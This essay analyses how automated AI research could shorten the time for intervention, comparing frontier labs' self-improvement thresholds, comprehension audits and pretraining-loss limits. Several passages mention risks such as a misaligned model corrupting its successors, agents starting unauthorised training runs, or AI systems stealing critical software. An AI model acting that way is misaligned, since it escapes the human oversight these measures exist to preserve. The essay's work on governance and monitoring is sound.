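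As companies rely more on AI, some interventions become too disruptive to use long before they become impossible. If AI makes researchers u times as productive, switching it off removes a fraction 1 − 1/u of their output. The loss is a third when u is 1.5, three-quarters when it is 4, and 90% when it is 10. The real loss could be larger, because people may have forgotten how to do the work themselves or never learned. A manager who would have switched off misbehaving agents for a week in 2025 might look for almost any alternative in 2027.

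Toner and colleagues expect competition to push developers, even those who dislike the effects, to automate as fast as they can, and to leave less time for people to review the results. The gaps between companies are small. In March 2026, the best models from four companies were within 25 points of each other on Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. On a chess-style rating scale, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons. A company that paused for a few months could easily lose such a lead.

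A pause in one country might not be enough either. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Controls on the American company would then no longer control the technology. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has called for a global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced development and verify that everyone complies. Of the actions in the table, this most resembles the one with the longest delay.

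### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI can advance quickly and unexpectedly, so policymakers often have to decide before there is much scientific evidence about a risk. Measures taken early may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk at all.

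On Anthropic's index, even a sensible wait for one more data point could leave an official almost no time to intervene. In mid-December 2026, AI would lead about 43% of the work on the straight line and 79% on the logistic curve, so a new figure for that date would probably rule out one of them. If Anthropic took a month to publish the figure, it would appear in mid-January, about two weeks before AI reached 90% on the logistic curve.

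The dilemma is less severe for actions that require few resources and are easy to reverse, such as drafting a rule without adopting it. The *International AI Safety Report* also points to early-warning systems that trigger specific measures when specific evidence appears, and to requirements that developers show a model is safe before they release it. Under such a requirement, a lack of evidence delays the developer instead of the regulator.

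Anthropic wrote in June that AI able to build its own successors is not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Whether that is true depends on how quickly AI affects the world as well as how quickly it improves.

### Why there may be more time

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capability. A bank or hospital that buys a better model still has to test it, train its staff, reorganise their work and settle who is liable for mistakes. If most harms arise from this kind of use, the window for preventing them closes years after AI research is automated, and ordinary legislation can still be in time.

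The three also take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it will end in superintelligence. They see a widening gap between how well AI does work that a program can check and how well it does open-ended work. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, and much of that would be useful whichever forecast is right.

In a separate note, Narayanan objects to reading Anthropic's chart as a countdown. He argues that delegating tasks to AI does not automate them, that automating tasks does not automate the whole process, and that an automated process need not produce faster progress. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they ship software only moderately faster, they still need human engineers, and it's unclear whether their users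 are better off. Narayanan expects much the same as the share of AI-led research approaches 100%.

Narayanan expects that even if AI could do every task people can specify, humans would still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to describe. This would limit the speed of research, which he considers good because it would keep people involved at enough points to stay in control. He sees the real danger as a closed loop in which AI develops its successors without people. He would regulate that loop directly, which he thinks is more tractable than limiting computing power.

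A further objection is that individual researchers can become more productive while their field slows down. Narayanan argues that this has already happened across science, and that AI may make it worse because people who use similar models get similar ideas. Such a slowdown might not show up in internal benchmark scores until later.

METR's findings weaken the comparison with ordinary software. Anthropic's progress on measurable tasks roughly doubled in speed over the year in which its staff began to let Claude lead research, but the speedup began months before Claude led even 1% of the work. The share of AI-led work is therefore a poor indicator of the pace of progress, which supports part of Narayanan's case.

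Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, falls between these two camps. Davidson now thinks it much more likely than before that AI will soon fully automate its own research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. Davidson still finds it plausible that limited computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

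Davidson also shows why doubts about METR's 80% are less reassuring than they seem. If neither AI nor hiring and experiment compute caused most of the acceleration, then a given amount of research effort must be producing more progress than people thought. That would strengthen any future feedback loop once AI supplies much of the effort.

If Davidson's moderate view is right, some actions would still be possible after full automation, but people would have to respond to much faster progress. At five times today's pace, AI would advance as much during a year-long response as it now does in five years.

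### Could the response speed up too?

Chan and colleagues point out that faster progress could itself spur policymakers to act. Governments can move quickly when a threat is obvious. In March 2020, the United States adopted a relief law of about $2 trillion two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over COVID-19. Six months for implementation may therefore be too pessimistic once politicians are frightened. But sending out money is easier than checking what happens inside a data centre. People were also visibly dying by March 2020, whereas research that speeds up inside a company may do no visible harm until late.

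AI could also help people respond. Chan and colleagues mention better forecasting, which might give officials more notice, and automated tools for overseeing AI research. These tools would shorten the response delay only if people had good reason to trust them.

Control over computing power might keep some forms of intervention possible until late in the automation of AI research. AI systems that do research need chips as much as human researchers do, and the chips sit in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. A government could cut off a data centre's power or limit its use even after every human researcher had left. By then, a rule requiring those researchers' approval would no longer work, because none of them would be there to give it.

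A fixed limit on the number of chips a developer can use steadily loses its effect. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the developer needs only a third as many chips next year for the same work. The limit also fails if a copy of the system is already running somewhere the government does not know about or cannot reach.

The most direct way to lengthen the window is to slow development. Suppose the window will close in 15 months at the current pace, but an agreement would take 30 months to negotiate. Halving the pace immediately would give negotiators just enough time. A company can slow down within weeks, which could leave time for slower measures such as an agreement, provided that competitors also slow down and people use the extra time.

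### Evidence that would favour each view

The strongest evidence for a short window would be further acceleration at Anthropic without faster growth in computing power or staff, especially if another company showed the same. A steady pace would be weaker evidence, because AI's growing help might only be offsetting diminishing returns. The kind of work AI takes over would also matter. A rise from 26% to 60% that came from debugging and data preparation would be consistent with either view. If AI chose research directions well and people rarely overruled it, that would be hard to reconcile with Narayanan's expectation that humans remain a bottleneck.

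A longer window would look more likely if the share of work led by AI levelled off for two or three quarters and the remaining work was mostly planning and judgement. It would also look more likely if the gap widened between what models can do inside companies and what organisations elsewhere do with them. Either pattern would take most of a year to establish, so people who correctly expect a long window may be unable to show it for many months. Evidence of a short window, by contrast, could appear in a single quarter.

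The political response delay in the first example can also be tested in May 2027, six months after METR's report on Anthropic. The delay is too long if a government has put a binding measure on research automation into effect by then, and probably too short if officials are still discussing whether to collect the figures.

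## When should a warning trigger action?

People who want to act on signs of acceleration have to decide how much proof to wait for, because the more reliable signs tend to come late. They can decide beforehand by setting an early-warning threshold, a level of some measure that triggers a stated action. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for automated research, but it was still working out what that implied.

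### The price of waiting for proof

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI research is about to accelerate dangerously. Acting means a loss of 1 unit, and being unprepared for a dangerous acceleration means a loss of 3. An early signal, such as a jump in benchmark scores, appears in 80% of the dangerous cases and 30% of the harmless ones. A late signal, such as a full year of faster progress, appears in 95% of the dangerous cases and 5% of the harmless ones. Acting early averts the whole loss of 3, but acting late averts only part of it.

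Of 100 such situations, 20 are dangerous and 80 are harmless. The early signal gives 16 true alarms and 24 false ones, and misses 4 dangerous cases. Acting on all 40 alarms causes a loss of 40 units, and the missed cases add another 12, for a total of 52, or 0.52 per situation.

| Policy | Alarms in 100 situations | False alarms | Cost of acting | Remaining loss | Cost per situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
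| Act on the early signal | 40 | 24 | 40 | 12 | 0.52 |
| Act on the late signal, averting a third of the loss | 23 | 4 | 23 | 41 | 0.64 |
| Act on the late signal, averting two-thirds of the loss | 23 | 4 | 23 | 22 | 0.45 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0.60 |

If late action averts only a third of the loss, acting on the early signal is the cheapest policy, even though most of its alarms are false. Acting on the late signal is then worse than doing nothing, even though that signal is right 83% of the time. Responding to it costs 1 and averts a loss of only 1 when the danger is real, so the false alarms make the policy a net loss.

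Waiting becomes the best policy once late action averts more than about 54% of the loss. Whether to wait therefore depends heavily on how quickly the opportunity to intervene disappears. Someone who expects full automation within a year and someone who expects years of bottlenecks can both be right to respond differently to the same signal.

The best choice also depends on the other inputs. If being unprepared caused a loss of 10 units instead of 3, it would be better to act on the early signal even when late action averted two-thirds of the loss. If the chance of danger were only 5%, acting on the early signal would lead to more than twice the loss of never acting. The table's case for early action is not strong. It fails if the loss from acting is more than 1.2 units, which it easily could be once we count the damage a false alarm does to the credibility of the next one.

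Acting makes sense when the probability of danger, multiplied by the loss that action would prevent, exceeds the loss that action would cause. In the example, early action makes sense once the probability of danger is above one-third, so a decision-maker who waits until danger is more likely than not has waited too long.

A middle course is to use the early signal to trigger only preparations, such as drafting a rule or installing monitoring, and then to act on the late signal. Suppose the preparations cost 0.2 and allow the late action to avert the whole loss. If the two signals err independently, this policy costs about 0.42 per situation, less than any policy in the table. Acting fully on the early signal becomes better if the prepared late action averts less than about 77% of the loss.

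### What Anthropic's threshold requires

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company can meet its threshold for automated research in either of two ways:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- The company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier pace, and it is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause.

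The doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

Over at least three generations of models, the new pace has to be double both what Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest pace it ever sustained without such help. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. These conditions guard against false alarms from one unusually good model or a large purchase of chips.

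The threshold can rest on a leading or a lagging measure, depending on which part of it the company uses. An observed doubling is a lagging measure because the research behind it has already happened. An expected doubling is a leading measure, and so is a model's ability to replace staff, because the model would have that ability before the company replaced anyone.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to do ambitious security research, systematically assess its models' alignment, log all critical AI development, and use AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. Its risk reports will describe progress on these plans, and at least one external party will review the reports.

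Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says every leading developer should be able to make a strong argument that not even a well-resourced state could steal its models, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these standards on its own.

Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither condition is met in a close race with at least one careless competitor, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

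Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must both approve the decision if it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other companies already create. External reviewers can criticise a decision publicly but cannot block it.

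### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

In the first week of November 2026, Anthropic's stock-market filing still said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra read METR's report as showing that the company had already met it.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended its filing on 10 November to state that it met the threshold. Anthropic based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the amended filing concerned a trend.

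Anthropic therefore acted on the leading part of its definition. Zinner thinks it matters that the policy allows this, because a company that waits for benchmarks to establish a faster trend makes its safety decision after the research that decision was supposed to govern. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast because they have not seen it. The filing does not identify the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts from METR's report. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the evidence.

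Anthropic also warned in its 26 October filing that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. In its 2 November filing, it added that this had happened before.

METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, almost 17 weeks before the company declared it met. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by then. But someone who leans towards "no" may still put the chance at 40%, which in the earlier example is enough to justify acting. In August the company treated a central estimate just below 2 as below the threshold. With a threshold based on probability, it would instead have had to estimate how likely it was that the true figure was at least 2.

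It is unclear what the declaration has changed. Anthropic says that it is "evaluating the implications" and will publish further reports. Zinner found no announcement outside the filing, and on 2 December Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current. Anthropic's promises to delay development apply to "highly capable" models that it has built or will imminently build, so if a threshold is met on the basis of expectations, it is debatable when those promises begin to apply.

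### A threshold that keeps changing

A company that sets its own threshold can change the threshold when it is close to reaching it. Anthropic introduced a threshold for automated research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for AI that could fully automate entry-level research and one for AI that could dramatically accelerate progress. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then revised the threshold in April and again on 8 July, a week before the date that its August risk report covered.

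The July revision clarified that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays the same. For example, AI might double the pace by keeping progress at 10 index points a year when it would otherwise have slowed to 5. The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and Anthropic argues that the trend may simply continue if other factors keep slowing research as fast as AI speeds it up.

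That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it leaves out a risk. The company in the example depends on AI for half its progress, and the need for oversight grows with that dependence even if progress does not speed up. Progress could also jump as soon as the other factors stopped getting worse.

Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, it declared the threshold met four months after the revisions, which counts against the suspicion that it revised the threshold to avoid meeting it.

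The change in consequences matters more. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". METR later estimated that the acceleration had begun four months before that, though nobody had established this at the time. Although Anthropic no longer promises to slow down alone, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry in September to slow the improvement of its models, according to Chan and Huamani.

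If one careful company pauses and three careless ones continue, the careful company loses its influence over the others, and progress may hardly slow. But every leading company can make this same argument against pausing alone. A commitment to pause at a threshold is therefore credible only if competitors accept a similar one or a government enforces it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave a "leading" and a "lagging" indicator for Critical, its highest level of self-improvement capability. The leading indicator was a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator was a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If a model met either one, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level. An internal advisory group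 made recommendations, the company's leadership decided, and a board committee oversaw the process.

A fivefold speed-up is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's doubling, and requiring it to be sustained delays the trigger further. If "several months" means four, the company would make 20 months of progress at the old rate before it met the lagging indicator. The framework's lower level, High, required only that a model help each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. That level led to tighter security but not to a halt.

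Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also had a lagging and a leading test. The lagging test was whether a model had already helped make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The leading test was whether a model could fully automate the work of any team of AI researchers at Google for about the same cost. If a model met either test, the framework called for stronger protection against theft and a reasoned safety case before large-scale use inside the company, and internal governance bodies would review the response. Either company may have changed its thresholds since 2025, as Anthropic has.

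### Pausing at a doubling

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note from March of that year, proposes a stricter response to the same kind of evidence. It puts the danger level at AI that could triple the pace of software progress compared with 2020–23. A company that used to halve the computing power needed to train a given model every year would then halve it every four months. Because a tripling could quickly lead to something faster, Forethought wants companies to act on either of two earlier signs:

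- The company has made three years' worth of software progress in 18 months or less, and this is plausibly due to AI.
- AI can do enough research tasks by itself that a tripling might come soon.

If the company sees either sign, it should pause development unless it already has strong protections. These include security that could withstand attacks by a state, enough monitoring to rule out a misaligned model corrupting its successors, and an outside body that approves high-stakes decisions.

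The long measuring period reduces the risk that a lucky streak triggers a pause, but it also delays the warning. If software progress suddenly becomes s times as fast, the company meets the threshold of three years' progress in 18 months only after 18/(s − 1) months at the new pace. Forethought would accept a threshold of one year's progress in 6 months if AI is highly likely to be the cause, which shortens the wait to 6/(s − 1) months.

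| New pace of software progress | Wait under the 18-month test | Wait under the 6-month test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18 months | 6 months |
| 2.5 times | 12 months | 4 months |
| 3 times | 9 months | 3 months |

Cotra first estimated that Anthropic's software would have to progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the company's overall progress to double, then widened the range. If software had progressed that fast since October 2025, the 18-month test would have been met between July and October 2026, when Anthropic was already close to Forethought's danger level. The shorter test would have been met in January or February 2026. But few people could have said then that AI was highly likely to be the cause, and METR thinks other factors contributed at first. The comparison assumes that Anthropic's earlier pace was similar to that of 2020–23.

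The main objection to this proposal is that false alarms would cause unnecessary pauses. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, for example, but AI agents were probably not the cause. Under Forethought's proposal, a company in that position would pause at least temporarily while it worked out the cause. A few weeks' pause might be acceptable, but finding the cause could take much longer. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and could still only guess at AI's share of the acceleration.

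Forethought's second sign doesn't require waiting for research to accelerate, but it creates a different kind of false alarm. A company might test whether AI can do five out of ten research tasks alone, and models can pass such a test without speeding up research much. Forethought suggests that the company then give the model to a small group of employees, measure its effect in a randomised trial, and, if it continues, check again every month for six months. This limits the consequences of a mistake and produces better evidence, although METR's experience suggests that trials become harder to run once staff are unwilling to work without AI.

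### Deadlines instead of triggers

A threshold can also serve as a deadline. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a two-day workshop with 20 experts to list what companies should have in place before each of two thresholds.

By the time AI agents automate most internal research and engineering, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems. They should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run. By the time agents can rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help, developers should promptly tell their governments about any potentially catastrophic risks. They should also have security that stops both people and AI systems from stealing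 critical software. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

A company reaches the first threshold when it would lose more productivity by going without AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. That happens at an uplift of roughly 2. Greenblatt's guess for April 2026 was below that level, and Kwa's later estimate was above it, so Anthropic may have passed the first deadline by mid-2026.

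Clymer and colleagues warn that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. Companies that started when the paper appeared, in April 2025, would finish in spring 2027 at the earliest. Starting only once the threshold is reached would be far too late for these practices, which is a strong reason to treat the threshold as a deadline for having them ready. False alarms are also less of a problem for this kind of preparation, because understanding training and securing models are useful even if automation takes longer than expected.

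The weakness is that nothing happens if a company misses the deadline, because the thresholds aren't binding. The paper calls them "communication tools, not triggers for action". Clymer and colleagues also thought growing automation was unlikely to catch developers off guard. Relying on that is risky because Anthropic admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards, although a company could miss faster progress and still notice that AI is doing more of the work.

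### Testing whether staff understand the work

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic and OpenAI now publish a good deal about how much their agents do, but that neither has set levels at which those figures would trigger limits. Bodkin and colleagues doubt that anyone can say what share of AI-written code or AI-led work is too much. One researcher in a survey they cite said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion.

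Their alternative is to test people. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to the training method or a new dataset, and questions the staff responsible for it without letting them use AI. The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Between them, the staff need to show three levels of understanding:

- a thorough grasp of the design, of how the implementation behaves and of the process that produced it
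- good familiarity with the key findings and the analysis
- only the industry's normal level of understanding of why the model itself behaves as it does, which nobody can fully explain

If a unit fails, it must stop developing the affected work, and any release that depends on it, until it has fixed the problem. If it fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything and must also withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Staff can appeal.

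This threshold measures the oversight gap more directly than the pace of progress does. Staff could fail while research was still going at its usual speed, which would give warning before benchmarks showed any acceleration. A false alarm is also much less disruptive than under Forethought's plan, because it stops one piece of work instead of a whole company.

There is reason to expect some failures. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite a randomised experiment in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code grew while human reviewers left fewer comments per line.

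How well the audits work depends on how many contributions the auditors check. If staff do not understand 10% of their contributions, 20 randomly chosen audits have an 88% chance of finding at least one failure. If the figure is 1%, the chance is only 18%, and a single serious flaw in a training method could be in a contribution nobody audited.

Staff could also game the audits. A team that let agents do everything might ask an agent for a briefing the night before and learn it well enough to pass. That would be better than no understanding, but it wouldn't show that anyone could have caught an error during the work. Auditors could ask contributors to predict the effect of a change or find a planted mistake, which would be harder to rehearse for.

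Strict audits would also limit research to the speed at which people can understand it. People who fear rapid automation may see that as an advantage, but if only one company adopted such audits, it would fall behind its competitors.

### Limits on pretraining loss

The newest proposals would limit the models themselves. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers commit not to cross common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve and weighed the idea's advantages and drawbacks.

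Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss shows how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

loss = −average of ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Developers often convert loss to perplexity, which is e^loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely options. At a perplexity of 5, it has only half as many to choose from.

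Loss gives an early warning because a company can measure it before training the model further and before anyone uses the model for research. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that loss has also remained useful while many benchmarks have saturated.

But pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would push companies to get more out of that later stage, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan thinks a complete system for pacing development would have to address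 these drawbacks.

The AI Futures Project examined a simple version of the limit, in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show that a company could cheat by training a model to give the letter Z a probability of zero. The model's loss would be infinite the first time a Z appeared, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but it might be unclear whether a company was cheating if it made a subtler change, such as splitting text into pieces differently or training on a somewhat different objective.

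The limit would also allow unused discoveries to build up. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, companies could apply a threefold gain almost immediately after a one-year limit is lifted. A thief could use the same discoveries before then. Today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it, and would support it much more strongly if it also restricted new pretraining algorithms. They argue that a flawed common standard can be improved over time, and that a build-up of unused discoveries is harmful on balance only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained.
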